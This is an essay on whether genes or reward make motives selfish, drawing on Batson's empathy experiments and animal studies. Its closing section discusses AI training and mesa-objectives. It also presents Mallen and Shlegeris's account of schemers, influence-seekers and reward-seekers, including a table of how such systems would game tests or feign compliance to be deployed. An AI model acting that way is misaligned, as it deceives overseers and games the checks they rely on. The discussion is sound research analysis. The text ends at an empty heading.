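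Papineau rejects this kind of conclusion. He imagines "super-rational" beings whose only aim is to pass on their genes, and who choose every action by how likely it is to achieve that. People, however, go on eating chocolate after they learn that it makes them fat and does nothing for their reproductive success. Selection gave us more immediate goals, such as warmth and sex. His comparison can also be applied to parents. Few fathers would stop caring whether their only daughter wore a seat belt if they learned that she could not have children, but a super-rational father would, unless she was useful to his other relatives.

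Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, compares desires with organs to argue that the nearer effect should fix a desire's content. All the parts of a body contribute to survival and reproduction, but each has its own job. The heart's job is to pump blood, and it has done that job even if the blood carries no oxygen because the lungs have failed. Similarly, the job of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and the desire has succeeded when it does so, even if the stomach is not working and the water does no good.

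Parental love fits this pattern. Its function is to keep the child safe and well. If the child grows up healthy and becomes a monk, the love has fulfilled that function, even though the child doesn't pass on the parents' genes. So on Papineau's theory, a mother's love is a desire for her child's safety.

Millikan's theory may look more useful to the sceptic, because it ties what a mental state represents to the conditions in which using it helped. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving. On her theory, the state that triggers the snap represents food, since snapping helped frogs only when there was food to catch. The philosopher Paul Pietroski objected with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some of them detect red, and they enjoy the sight so much that they climb a hill every morning to see it. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that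 hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. Pietroski thinks the kimu obviously want to see red. They may never have met a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, they would eagerly walk to it. Millikan accepts that on her theory their mental state represents the absence of snorf.

Parental love would not be selfish even if its real object were whatever made smiling children worth looking after. A sceptic could suggest this by comparing parents to the kimu and arguing that they only seem to want their child to smile. But smiling children were worth looking after because they were thriving and were usually the parents' own. At most, then, parental love would be a desire for thriving offspring or for copies of one's genes, and neither of these is the parent's own good.

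But these theories do not rule out hedonism. Suppose a mother's only final desire is for relief from distress, and selection has made her son's danger distress her. Then the function of her desire is to bring relief. Papineau says that what a creature's states represent depends on how its mind is organised, including its structure of motives. Hedonists and their opponents disagree about that structure.

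Function-based theories are also controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who wants to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns. Probably nobody has wanted this before, so selection cannot have favoured the desire for its effects, but it is still a desire to do that. Papineau can reply that new desires combine concepts whose content comes from older desires, though he then has to explain which desires work this way. Even if function-based theories succeed, they do not make parental love a desire for the parent's own benefit, and if they fail, the sceptic can no longer use them to connect a motive's function to its aim.

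### Classical and non-classical altruism

Someone may accept that parents want their children's good and still feel that a desire's history can make it less altruistic. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, develop this idea by classifying motives by both what the desire is for and what produced it. They call a source egoistic if selection favoured it only because it increased its bearer's reproductive success. They call a source altruistic if selection favoured it at least partly because it increased someone else's reproductive success, even if the bearer gained too. Some desires may have a neutral source, for example if they are by-products of something else.

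| What the final desire is for | Altruistic or neutral source | Egoistic source |
|---|---|---|
| Another's good | Classical altruism | Non-classical altruism |
| Nobody's good in particular | Impersonal agency | Impersonal agency |
| One's own good | Egoism | Egoism |

Piccinini and Schulz count an inborn desire to help one's needy children as classical altruism, and a concern for others learned through reward as non-classical altruism. Even sea slugs, which are solitary, learn from reward and punishment, so the mechanism presumably did not evolve to benefit others. They think this kind of learning can strengthen desires as well as behaviour. Their example is soldiers, who come to care about their comrades through training, discipline and combat. Piccinini and Schulz still count this as altruism because the soldiers want their comrades to do well, and not as a means to something else.

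Piccinini and Schulz expect selection to favour each kind in different conditions. An inborn desire works well where helping has nearly always paid off, as with one's own young. It is harder for vampire bats and wolves, because group members come and go and some take help without giving any. If the conditions that make helping worthwhile vary between generations but stay much the same within a lifetime, an animal does better to learn when to care. But reward can only strengthen a desire that the animal already has from time to time, so the concern for others must first come from another source. They think this source is often classical altruism.

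According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they also count desires derived from self-interest as non-classical altruism. But their own definition requires a final desire, so it excludes people like the lobbyist who wants a politician to be pleased only for the sake of favours.

On the standard philosophical account, whether a desire is altruistic depends only on whether it is final, meaning held for its own sake, and whose good it aims at. Suppose two soldiers each want a wounded friend to live. One has an inborn tendency to care about the people around him, and the other learned to care through months of praise and punishment. If neither wants anything further from his friend's recovery, egoism cannot explain either desire. The second soldier's desire can still seem selfish, and the encyclopedia's explanation is that he has it only because he benefited from it. But that "because",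 like the one in step 2, refers to how he came to have the desire. Similarly, a woman whose parents once paid her to practise the piano may now play purely for love of the music.

The bottom row of the table also counts against the idea that a motive can be tainted by its origin. Nursing mothers get hungrier, presumably in part because eating more helped their babies. If a nursing mother wants a sandwich simply because she is hungry, her desire is self-interested, even if her hunger evolved to benefit her baby. Piccinini and Schulz accept this, since they define egoism by content alone. But if an altruistic origin cannot make a self-interested desire generous, it is hard to see why an egoistic origin should make a generous desire less generous.

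Piccinini and Schulz also suggest that the difference between altruism and egoism is narrower than people suppose, and probably less important ethically. The two soldiers are a reason to doubt this. The classification is more useful for predicting when people will come to care about one another and how long their concern will last. Piccinini and Schulz predict, for example, that if people bond with strangers and receive rewards for wanting to help them, they will go on helping long after anyone encourages it. (A similar question arises about AI systems that developers train with rewards.)

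### Self-deception as a hypothesis

The sceptic also claims that people who believe they are acting out of concern may be acting on an unconscious desire for their own benefit. This claim does not depend on the word "for". It is about how minds work now, and it could be true. A helper who unconsciously expected to gain would fail Kitcher's fourth condition for altruism.

Alexander and the biologist Robert Trivers gave a reason to expect such self-deception. People avoid partners who calculate what they would lose by helping, as in the envelope game, so seeming generous is an advantage. But a conscious fraud may give himself away. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes his own story does not show the signs of conscious lying and avoids the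 mental effort that lying usually takes. Alexander adds that people condemn conscious deception more severely than any other kind.

Alexander applies this to a story from a book on utilitarianism. A man and a woman are driving past an orchard, and she suggests picking a few apples. He says no, and asks what would happen if everyone picked some. Alexander points out that the man may gain by convincing her that he doesn't take whatever he can get. He could benefit without realising it, and would probably be more convincing if he were unaware of the benefit.

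But Alexander claims too much when he writes that his hypothesis, if correct, "amounts to a proof" that humans are "basically selfish (in reproductive terms)". The words in brackets make this a claim about genes rather than motives. If seeming kind is an advantage, selection could have produced people who really are kind, like the honest partners in Frank's restaurant. Alexander himself divides people who think they are altruists into self-deceivers and true altruists, and says the true altruists may gain or lose in evolutionary terms.

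The best evidence of self-deception would be help that follows changes in the helper's own payoff, without her admitting it to herself, while the other person's need stays the same. Suppose Helen visits her rich aunt every week and sincerely believes that she does it for her aunt's sake. Then she reads that the company in which her aunt had invested everything has collapsed. Her aunt is as lonely as before. If Helen starts to visit less often, and blames a workload that never kept her away in the past, she was probably hoping for an inheritance. (It would be less telling if her aunt had cut her out of the will, since Helen might then stay away because she was hurt.)

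One case would not prove much, so a researcher would want many, along with a comparison group of people whose aunts had never been rich. The size of the change matters too. If Helen went from four visits a month to three, she could have had both motives all along, as pluralists would expect. Egoism predicts that she would stop visiting once she no longer expected to gain anything from it, including pleasure or relief from guilt.

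The timing could also help distinguish self-deception from concern that developed through rewards. If Helen wanted her aunt to be happy only as a means to the inheritance, the desire should disappear soon after she takes in the news. If the rewarding visits had led her to care about her aunt for her aunt's own sake, that concern should survive the news and weaken only after many unrewarding visits.

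What people say about their own motives is much weaker evidence. Alexander thinks people resist his view partly because accepting it would be like admitting they are egoists, which would hurt their reputation. That may be so, but people who really cared about others would also reject his view.

### Partiality to relatives

Favouritism towards relatives, which sceptics often cite as evidence of hidden self-interest, is evidence about whom people care for, but it leaves open whether they care for them as a means to something else. Piccinini and Schulz report that many animals with complex minds help others roughly in proportion to how closely they are related, and most people would save their own child before a stranger's. A mother who would run into a burning house for her son but not for the boy next door may still want her son to live for his own sake. Kin selection can explain why her concern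 is so narrow, but that does not make it a concern for herself.

Some help for relatives is even a problem for egoism. By Hamilton's rule, selection can favour helping a sister even when it leaves the helper with fewer offspring. Piccinini and Schulz point out that an egoist would refuse to do this if her sense of well-being depended on things that promote her own survival and reproduction. She would help only if her relatives' success also made her feel better. They think an egoist's feelings are unlikely to match her genetic interests so well, though a fixed link of the kind Stich describes could produce that match. We would therefore expect favouritism towards relatives both from people who care about their relatives directly and from hedonists whose pleasures happen to match their genetic interests.

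Alexander criticises the philosopher Kai Nielsen for contrasting life insurance with selfish behaviour, because people nearly always buy it to benefit their relatives. They do buy it for that reason, but it pays out after they die, so a man who gives up his holidays to pay the premiums may be serving his genes but will never spend the money. He could be buying peace of mind for himself, but the money going to his children isn't evidence of that.

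## Experiments on why people and animals help

If Helen stopped visiting her aunt soon after the money was gone, that would suggest she had been visiting for the money. Psychologists use the same reasoning in experiments. They give someone a chance to help and an easier way to get a benefit that helping would bring her, then see whether she helps anyway. If she wanted to help only for that benefit, she should take the easier way.

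The American psychologist Daniel Batson (1991) has used this method to study helping that goes with empathy, by which he means feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone in need. He distinguishes empathy from "personal distress", which covers feelings such as alarm and anxiety. According to his empathy-altruism hypothesis, empathy produces a final desire to have the other person's need relieved. He doesn't claim that all helping has this motive.

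Both sides accept that people who feel more empathy tend to help more. An egoist might say that empathy is unpleasant and people help to get rid of it, or that people who feel for someone expect more blame or guilt if they don't help, or more praise if they do. Batson and his colleagues tested these explanations one at a time in more than 20 experiments over about ten years.

### Leaving Elaine

In one of their best-known experiments, from 1981, 44 women students each watched what they believed was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random moments while she worked on a task. Elaine was an actress in a recording. After two trials, she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the observer whether she would take Elaine's place.

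The experimenters had some observers read a questionnaire suggesting that Elaine's values and interests were very like their own, which tends to increase empathy, and had others read one suggesting that she was very different. They also let some observers leave at once if they refused to help, while the rest would have to watch eight more trials.

If people help only to end their own discomfort, those who can leave should do so, however much empathy they feel. If empathy makes people want Elaine's relief for its own sake, leaving won't satisfy that desire, because she will go on getting shocks. The table shows how many observers agreed to take the shocks.

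| | Elaine seemed similar (more empathy) | Elaine seemed different (less empathy) |
|---|---|---|
| **Free to leave** | 91% | 18% |
| **Had to keep watching** | 82% | 64% |

An easy exit made a large difference among the women who felt little in common with Elaine, but no detectable difference among the others. Each percentage comes from only 11 women, though, so one woman deciding differently would change it by nine points. Batson's group found the same pattern in several further experiments that varied empathy and escape in other ways.

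In 1983 Batson's group told people that the shocks would be at the highest of four levels, "clearly painful but not harmful". The pattern reversed, and even people who reported a lot of empathy were inclined to leave if they could. The group had expected this, since someone can really want another person's good and want to avoid severe pain even more. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute a failure to help to a stronger desire. The result also suggests that these students' concern for a stranger was fairly weak. By contrast, the psychologist Abigail Marsh and others have found that people who give a kidney to a stranger respond more strongly than most people to strangers' suffering.

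Walking out may not end the discomfort, though. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody who left his own mother in grave distress would expect to stop thinking about her. Perhaps the women who identified with Elaine stayed because they expected the memory to trouble them, as Lincoln did with the piglets. Eric Stocks and his colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could put the victim out of their minds. Even when people expected this to be easy, those who felt more empathy helped more. So a wish to escape the sight or the memory of suffering does not explain these results, though guilt still might.

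### Disapproval, guilt and pleasure

The best-known test of fear of disapproval comes from Jim Fultz, Batson and others in 1986. Women students read notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student from out of state who hoped to find a friend. To vary empathy, the experimenters asked some readers to imagine how Janet felt and others to focus objectively on her writing technique. Each reader was then unexpectedly given a chance to volunteer to spend time with her.

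Some readers decided in secret. They believed that nobody else would see Janet's notes, returned their answer in a sealed envelope, and knew Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. Others knew that both Janet and the experimenter would find out if they refused. Empathy increased helping in both groups. If empathy makes people help because they fear looking heartless, it should have had no effect on those who decided in secret.

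Guilt is harder to remove because people can feel it even when no one is watching. Batson's group reasoned that people feel less guilty when they have a good excuse for not helping. In one experiment, students saw a form showing that either five or two of the last seven people had pledged time to a woman in need. Students who felt little empathy were less likely to help if most others had refused, while those who felt a lot of empathy helped about as readily either way.

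A cleverer version required volunteers to pass a test before they could take someone else's shocks. Some heard that most students pass, and others that most fail. If the test is thought to be hard, a person who only wants a clear conscience can volunteer, make little effort and fail without blame. People with little empathy did worse when they thought the test was hard. Those with a lot of empathy did better, as we would expect if they wanted to qualify so that they could help. I find no easy egoistic explanation for this result, except that a very scrupulous person might feel guilty about not trying.

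The remaining possibility is that people help for the pleasure of having helped. In one study, people expected to be able to spare someone a series of shocks without sacrificing anything themselves. Some then learned that they would not get the chance, and some learned that the danger had passed anyway. People who wanted to feel proud of themselves should have been disappointed to miss the chance. But the moods of people who felt empathy improved whenever the other person escaped the shocks, whether or not they had helped.

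Their good mood suggests another egoistic motive, the wish to share in the victim's happiness. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments on this motive. In the first, some people knew they would hear how a woman was getting on if they helped her, and others knew they would not. In the other two, people heard how likely it was that someone in need had improved, then chose whether to receive news of her. People who want to share the joy should help less when no news will come and should want news most when it is likely to be good, but people who felt empathy did neither.

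The evidence is more mixed on whether people help because empathy makes them sad and they want to cheer themselves up. In 1987 Robert Cialdini and others gave students a placebo and told them it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so nothing they did could improve it. Students who believed this were not especially helpful, even when they felt a lot of empathy. Batson's group then told people that something else would soon cheer them up, and found that those who felt a lot of empathy still helped just as much.

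### Larger samples

Many small psychology experiments have failed to replicate, so it matters which of these results hold up. In 2018 William McAuliffe and his colleagues ran an online experiment with 680 people, after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan. People who felt more concern for someone in distress gave that person better support. Neither self-focused feelings nor a sense of overlap with the other person predicted better support. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the study reassuring, and I agree that it supports the link between concern and helping, but egoists accept that link too. The study did not vary how easily people could escape the situation or whether others would know what they did, so it replicated none of the results that count against egoism.

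It also found that asking people to imagine the victim's feelings did not clearly increase their concern, while asking them to stay objective reduced it. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and colleagues, 2020) combined many experiments and found the same. So the "high-empathy" readers of Janet's notes may have felt what people usually feel, while the others held it back. The comparison is still valid, because it only needs one group to feel more than the other, but these results suggest that many people feel some concern without prompting.

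The Janet experiment itself has replicated less well. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation or concern about social evaluation?*, repeated it with 280 students, giving the men a note from "Mark" instead. Neither the instructions nor the privacy of the decision significantly changed how many hours students volunteered. Students who said they felt more concern did volunteer for more hours, and this link was not significantly weaker when the decision was private.

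McCauley and colleagues call this a partial success. The original experiment's main advantage was that it produced empathy in some people, who then helped more. In the repeat, that effect disappeared, leaving only a correlation between empathy and helping. This correlation could have other causes, since the students who felt most for Janet might also have been more conscientious or lonelier themselves. The repeat also doesn't support the rival explanation that students volunteered mainly to avoid disapproval, because they didn't offer more hours when others would know.

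### Selves, gods and rules

In 1997 Cialdini and others raised a more radical objection, arguing that when we feel close to someone, the boundary between self and other blurs, so helping them partly helps us. They asked people to describe a relationship by choosing one of seven increasingly overlapping pairs of circles, and to rate how far they would use the word "we" to describe it. In three studies these ratings predicted willingness to help, and empathy made no further difference.

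Batson's group criticised the methods, ran two experiments of their own and again found a clear role for empathy. The objection also confuses two meanings of "the same". If Sophia saves at 30 so that she will be comfortable at 70, she is looking after herself, because she will be the same person at 70. Someone who picks two overlapping circles for herself and her sister means that they are close or alike, and still knows that they are two people. An observer who believed that she *was* Elaine would have no reason to offer to change places. So even if closeness explains helping better than empathy does, this would not make the help egoistic.

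Fear of divine punishment is a harder egoistic explanation to rule out. Many people believe in an all-knowing God who punishes selfishness, and sealed envelopes would hide nothing from such a God. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, if these people also think God is stricter about helping those they feel empathy for, this fear predicts the same results as altruism. It would also explain why people tried hard on the difficult test. If this explanation were right, empathy should increase helping only weakly among people with little religion. But in 2013, Laura Saslow and her colleagues reported a national survey and two experiments in which compassion predicted generosity more strongly in less religious people. These studies weaken the objection but do not rule it out, because they did not use Batson's procedures and the less religious participants were not necessarily atheists.

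The other concern in the encyclopedia is that people may help because a rule requires it. Batson calls the motivation to uphold a moral principle "principlism" and admits there is no clear evidence on whether it is a final desire. Cultures also teach many rules that few philosophers would call moral, and people may want to follow these rules for their own sake. Such people would be neither egoists nor altruists, like the woman who drove her neighbour to the clinic out of duty.

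McCauley and colleagues found that students who agreed that people should help those in need volunteered for more hours, especially when nobody would know. The researchers take this as a sign of genuine concern for strangers, but the students could equally have been acting on principle.

A general rule to help the needy would not explain the results with Elaine, though, since she got the same shocks whether or not she resembled the observer. The rule would have to be something like "help your own kind" or "help those you feel sorry for". The first rule is common enough to take seriously, and experiments that vary empathy by varying similarity cannot exclude it.

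Some helping may involve no final desire. In 2015 Filip Gęsiarz and Molly Crockett proposed that people sometimes help from habit, repeating actions that have benefited them before, or from inborn tendencies that benefited their ancestors. Habit may well explain why someone holds a door for the person behind them, but it is less likely to explain why someone chooses to take electric shocks in a stranger's place, which few people have done before.

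### Infants and chimpanzees

Very young children might be better evidence, since they have had less time to learn about reputation. Warneken and Tomasello found that 18-month-olds would cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult had dropped and could not reach. The children helped without being asked or rewarded, with no parent in the room, and even when they had to leave a new toy or climb over obstacles. Material rewards also made 20-month-olds less helpful later. Together, these findings make it unlikely that young children help in order to get material rewards.

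It rules out far fewer selfish motives than Batson's experiments do. The children may have received smiles and thanks for such help many times before and wanted more, or they may have liked the game of fetching.

In an experiment by Vaish and two colleagues (2009), children aged 18 and 25 months watched one adult take or destroy another's belongings while the victim showed no emotion. These children looked more concerned than those who had watched a harmless version, and they helped the victim more afterwards. The victim made no sound, so a wish to stop an unpleasant noise could hardly have been their motive.

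In 2012 Robert Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult struggled to reach something. The children's pupils shrank again if they helped, and by about as much if somebody else did. This counts against the idea that they wanted credit for helping, but it fits a wish to relieve their own tension as well as it fits concern for the adult.

Warneken and his colleagues also found that chimpanzees would hand over a stick that a person was reaching for, whether or not they got food for it. In another experiment, chimpanzees released a chain so that a second chimpanzee could open a door to a room with food in it. The helpers got none of the food, so hunger does not explain their behavior. They may have been bored, although they released the chain more often when it would help the other chimpanzee.

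Asked about studies of helping by children and other primates, Batson (2009) agreed that much of this helping is probably not based on empathy. If so, either it is not altruistic, which he thought "a very plausible alternative", or altruism has some source besides empathy.

### De Waal's layers of empathy

De Waal uses "empathy" more broadly, for any case in which one animal's emotional state affects another's. He thinks it has layers, like a Russian doll. The innermost is emotional contagion, as when one newborn starts to cry and soon all the others in the room are crying. In the next layer, which he calls sympathetic concern, the animal also assesses the other's situation and tries to improve it. In the outermost, it works out what the other needs. For example, when an infant ape whimpers because it can't cross from one tree to the next, its mother may stretch her body across the gap as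 a bridge.

He suggests that this began with parental care. Birds and mammals that were affected by their offspring's distress would have left more descendants than indifferent ones, and once the capacity existed, it could extend to companions. On his account, seeing another's emotion automatically activates the observer's own representation of that emotion, and the outer layers depend on this mechanism.

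Emotional contagion alone can make animals give up something they want. In experiments in the 1960s, rhesus monkeys stopped pulling a chain that brought them food when they saw that it also shocked another monkey. De Waal says it is unclear whether they were concerned about the other monkey, because they may have been avoiding their own distress at its reactions. He gives a clearer example of self-centred distress. When an infant rhesus monkey keeps screaming after an adult punishes it, other infants may embrace it or pile on top of it, apparently to calm themselves.

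De Waal's best evidence that chimpanzees feel concern for others is consolation. After a fight, a chimpanzee that took no part will often go up to the loser and put an arm round him. De Waal and his colleagues recorded hundreds of such approaches, and found that bystanders went to victims more often than to aggressors, and more often after serious attacks than after mild ones. They looked for the same behaviour in monkeys and found none.

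Consolation seems to require more than emotional contagion, since an animal that was merely upset would have no special reason to approach. But the consoler may still be trying to relieve its own distress, the explanation Batson tested with Elaine. A badly beaten chimpanzee screams more, which gives others more reason to quiet him, and in an enclosure they may be unable to move out of earshot. De Waal writes that empathy gives the helper "an emotional stake in the recipient's well-being". That could mean that the helper feels better because the other has recovered, or that it helps in order to feel better. Psychologists can separate these in people by changing what they expect to feel, for example by telling them they will soon forget the experience, but this is much harder to do with chimpanzees.

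### Rats, mice and company

In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason reported that rats would free a trapped companion. They put one rat inside a narrow tube with a door that opened only from outside, and let its cagemate roam around the tube. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door. Only 5 of 40 did so in control conditions, such as an empty tube or one containing a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate, rats typically opened both and left some of the chocolate for their cagemates.

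A lonely rat might open the door to get company. Bartal and her colleagues tested for this and found that rats kept opening the door when it let the trapped rat out into a separate space. But those rats had first learned to open the door when doing so brought company, so they may have continued from habit. Alan Silberberg and others reported in 2014 that rats did not learn to free a companion if they had never been able to join it afterwards. In 2020, however, Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel found that rats did learn to pull a chain that let a companion out of a pool of water into a dry compartment, though the two could not meet there. A desire for company therefore probably explains some rescues but not all.

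Relieving one's own distress remains a strong candidate for the motive behind helping. In 2016 Bartal and her colleagues gave rats a drug that reduces anxiety. The rats still opened a tube to get chocolate but mostly didn't free trapped companions. A free rat seems to help only if the trapped rat's distress upsets it. This fits egoism well, but an altruistic rat might also need to be upset before it noticed that anything was wrong.

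Mice react to companions that show no distress. In 2025, teams led by Li Zhang and Weizhe Hong reported in *Science* that mice that find a companion unconscious from an anaesthetic sniff and groom it with growing intensity. In Zhang's experiments, the mice then bit the companion's mouth and often pulled its tongue out, which opened the airway. They also usually removed a small object that the researchers had put in its mouth. They did more of this for mice they knew. The unconscious mice woke sooner when they received this attention.

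An unconscious mouse does not squeal or struggle, so a mouse that helps it cannot be trying to stop its cries. The unconscious mouse also cannot groom back, so the helper cannot be seeking ordinary, immediate social contact. But the helper may want its companion awake for later company, or may find an unresponsive body disturbing. The mice in Zhang's study treated dead companions the same way as unconscious ones. This suggests that they were responding to stillness, which they could do without any idea of the other's good. Such a response could have evolved because it sometimes revived relatives, just as mother rats evolved to fetch whatever calls and smells like a pup.

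### How far the evidence reaches

Each of Batson's experiments removes one possible benefit of helping and leaves others in place. Elaine's observers could stop watching her but could not escape their guilt, and Janet's readers could avoid disapproval but not their sadness. Someone with several selfish reasons to help might therefore have helped in every experiment. Batson denies that any combination of the known egoistic explanations fits the results. He has a good reason, since letting people leave should have reduced helping somewhat if relief were even part of why they helped Elaine. But an experiment with 11 people in each group would, more often than not, fail to detect a real fall in helping from 90 to 60 per cent.

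Batson's method also works only by changing what people believe they will gain. It therefore could not detect a helper like Stich's parent, whose desire to help does not depend on such beliefs, though whether she is an egoist is doubtful.

The results make the most popular egoistic explanations unlikely for one kind of case, in which a person, usually an American student, feels concern for a stranger and can help with only a moderate sacrifice. They don't show how common such cases are. They are also better evidence against egoism than for altruism, because a desire to follow a rule would produce many of the same choices. The animal studies show that animals sometimes help without any material reward, but nearly all of them leave open whether the animal wants relief for the one it helps or for itself.

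It would be useful to repeat the experiment with Elaine, or the test that people could fail on purpose, using several hundred participants and a plan published in advance. Showing again that people help those they feel concern for would add little.

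## Training objectives and learned motivations in AI

Just as people infer from selfish genes that people are selfish, some infer that AI systems want reward, the numerical score that developers use to train many of them. To judge that inference, we first need to know how reward affects the systems.

### What reward does

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine those probabilities. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. An algorithm makes small adjustments to the parameters so that the actual next words become more probable.

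The resulting model is good at continuing text, but this is not always useful. It may follow a question with more questions, as Hanada (2026) points out in *Deep Learning for Physicists*. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and a grader gives each one a reward. The grader may be a program that checks whether an answer is correct, or a second model that predicts which responses people would prefer.

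Suppose that the model gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y|x), and that y earns a reward R. In the simplest method, each parameter θ changes in proportion to

R × ∂ log π(y|x)/∂θ.

The second factor is the change that would make this response more probable, much as in pretraining. The reward only determines the size of that change.

A toy model has a single parameter, the log-odds that it answers "no" when asked whether 91 is prime. It starts with a 25 per cent chance of answering "no", which is correct (91 is 7 × 13) and earns a reward of 1. Answering "yes" earns 0, so the parameter doesn't change. If the model answers "no", one training step of size 1 raises the chance of "no" to about 41 per cent. The reward is a number in the training algorithm's arithmetic and is never an input to the model. Training also cannot strengthen an answer that the model never gives.

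### Selection and training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) compare training with evolution in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap is optimised to keep water in a bottle, because a designer searched for a shape that would do this, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. A trained system might be like the bottle cap, or it might contain its own search process, which compares possible plans by some standard and picks the best.

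Hubinger and colleagues call the standard used in training the base objective and the system's own standard, if it has one, the mesa-objective. They illustrate the difference with evolution. Selection favoured fitness, but the human brains it produced pursue other things, as people who decide not to have children show. Training could likewise favour one objective and produce a system that pursues another.

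For example, a system might be trained to find its way through mazes, with a reward for reaching a door. If every door in training is red, a system that aims for doors and one that aims for red things would do equally well. Their behavior would differ only in a maze that separates the two goals, such as one with blue doors and red furniture.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call this comparison "an evocative analogy" and say they don't expect it to withstand intense scrutiny. Their term "mesa-objective" is narrower than my term "learned motivation". By a learned motivation, I mean anything inside a trained system that steers its choices toward some outcomes, whether or not the system searches through plans.

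### "It was trained on reward, so it wants reward"

The mistaken inference about AI goes like this:

1. Training adjusted the system so that it would earn more reward.
2. The system now does things that earn reward.
3. Therefore it wants reward.

Both premises are true of the toy model once it has learned to output "no", but a model with one parameter is too simple to have any desires.

Everyday descriptions of training make it easy to infer a motive from a training objective. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes models rewarded both for putting an answer in a box and for getting it right. If the problems are too hard, the model soon boxes every answer while its accuracy stays near zero. Boxed answers become more probable because they are the only ones that earn any reward, but the guide calls the reward for boxing the one "the model will chase".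 Like Dawkins's "sloppy language" about genes, the phrase is harmless as long as the writer can translate it back into a statement about which answers were reinforced.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued against the inference in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes his view as being that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into a system, each of which operates in particular contexts. Suppose a robot earns reward for picking up trash. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that computation might be "if there is trash in the middle of the picture, grab it". Because this rule is about trash, the robot could become excellent at its job without representing reward, and then it could not want reward.

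Turner's argument shows that reward need not become a system's goal, but it does not rule this out. If the computation behind a rewarded action included working out what the grader would reward, training would strengthen that step too.

### Three ways to score well

Mallen and Shlegeris offer a way to predict which motivations training will favour. They treat a system's behaviour as the product of many "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what it does. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. They use this definition to predict behaviour and do not claim that anything inside the system looks like a belief or a desire. A pattern tends to gain influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it.

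They draw this as a graph of causes and effects. For a system that writes code and earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing a reward model, a simplified version is:

actions → tests passed and reward model's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

To see how strongly training favours an aim, we ask whether pursuing it would increase the influence of the pattern behind it. Suppose a system wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. Editing the file gains it no influence, because training does not use the file. If it cannot edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both the number in the file and the reward that training does use. Whether training favours an aim therefore depends partly on what else the system can do.

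On this graph, three kinds of motivation can lead to the highest possible score. "Fitness-seekers" aim to be selected, or to get something that closely causes selection, such as reward. "Schemers" pursue selection as a means to some later result, such as long-term power, as the lobbyist pleases the politician. "Kludges" are patchworks of smaller aims, such as passing tests and flattering the user, that together happen to earn full reward. The table splits fitness-seekers into two types and shows what each system would do in an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer it high reward for doing something harmful.

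| Motivation | Final aim | In an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Reward | Takes the reward |
| Influence-seeker | Its own continued influence | Refuses, so that developers will deploy it |
| Schemer | A later result, such as power | Refuses, for the same reason |
| Kludge | Many small aims | Depends on the aims |

A system with exactly the motivation its developers intended may score slightly lower in training than a reward-seeker. Suppose 5 of 100 coding tasks have faulty tests that only wrong code can pass. A system motivated only to write the code the user asked for will pass 95, while a reward-seeker will pass all 100. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by fixing the tests or by changing the training instructions to ask for whatever the tests reward.

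Reward cannot choose among motivations that earn the same score, so the outcome also depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. Pretraining is one source. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying certain kinds of cheating that would have paid, so they keep behaving more like the pretrained model. Developers also hold the model near its starting point on purpose, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains, partly to prevent cheating. A common method subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to

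(its starting probability) × e^(reward/β).

Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep the same relative probability. If the model was four times as likely to solve a problem one way as another, and both solutions earn full reward, it should still be four times as likely after training. This result is about responses, but something similar may be true of the motivations behind them.

Other priors favour different motivations. A single general aim may take fewer parameters to store than many specific ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are also many more possible long-term goals than versions of reward-seeking, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out each time that earning reward serves its plan. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that if this extra reasoning is never needed in training, it might disappear and leave a system that wants reward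 for its own sake. Nobody knows how strong any of these effects is.

Sober and Wilson made a similar argument about parents, based on the principle that a direct guide is usually more reliable than an indirect one. For parents, the principle favours concern for the child. In training, the grader's verdict is what matters, so the principle favours aiming at that verdict over wanting what the user wants, unless the two always agree. A reward-seeker that meets a new kind of task can work out what the grader will reward, while a model with a patchwork of aims may have none that fits. A patchwork may still be enough if developers use only a few kinds of grader.

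Mallen and Shlegeris also admit that the order of events may matter too much for their graph to be useful. A system that tries a cheat early in training and is caught a few times may never try it again, even if a subtler version would later have earned reward.

### Where the comparison breaks down

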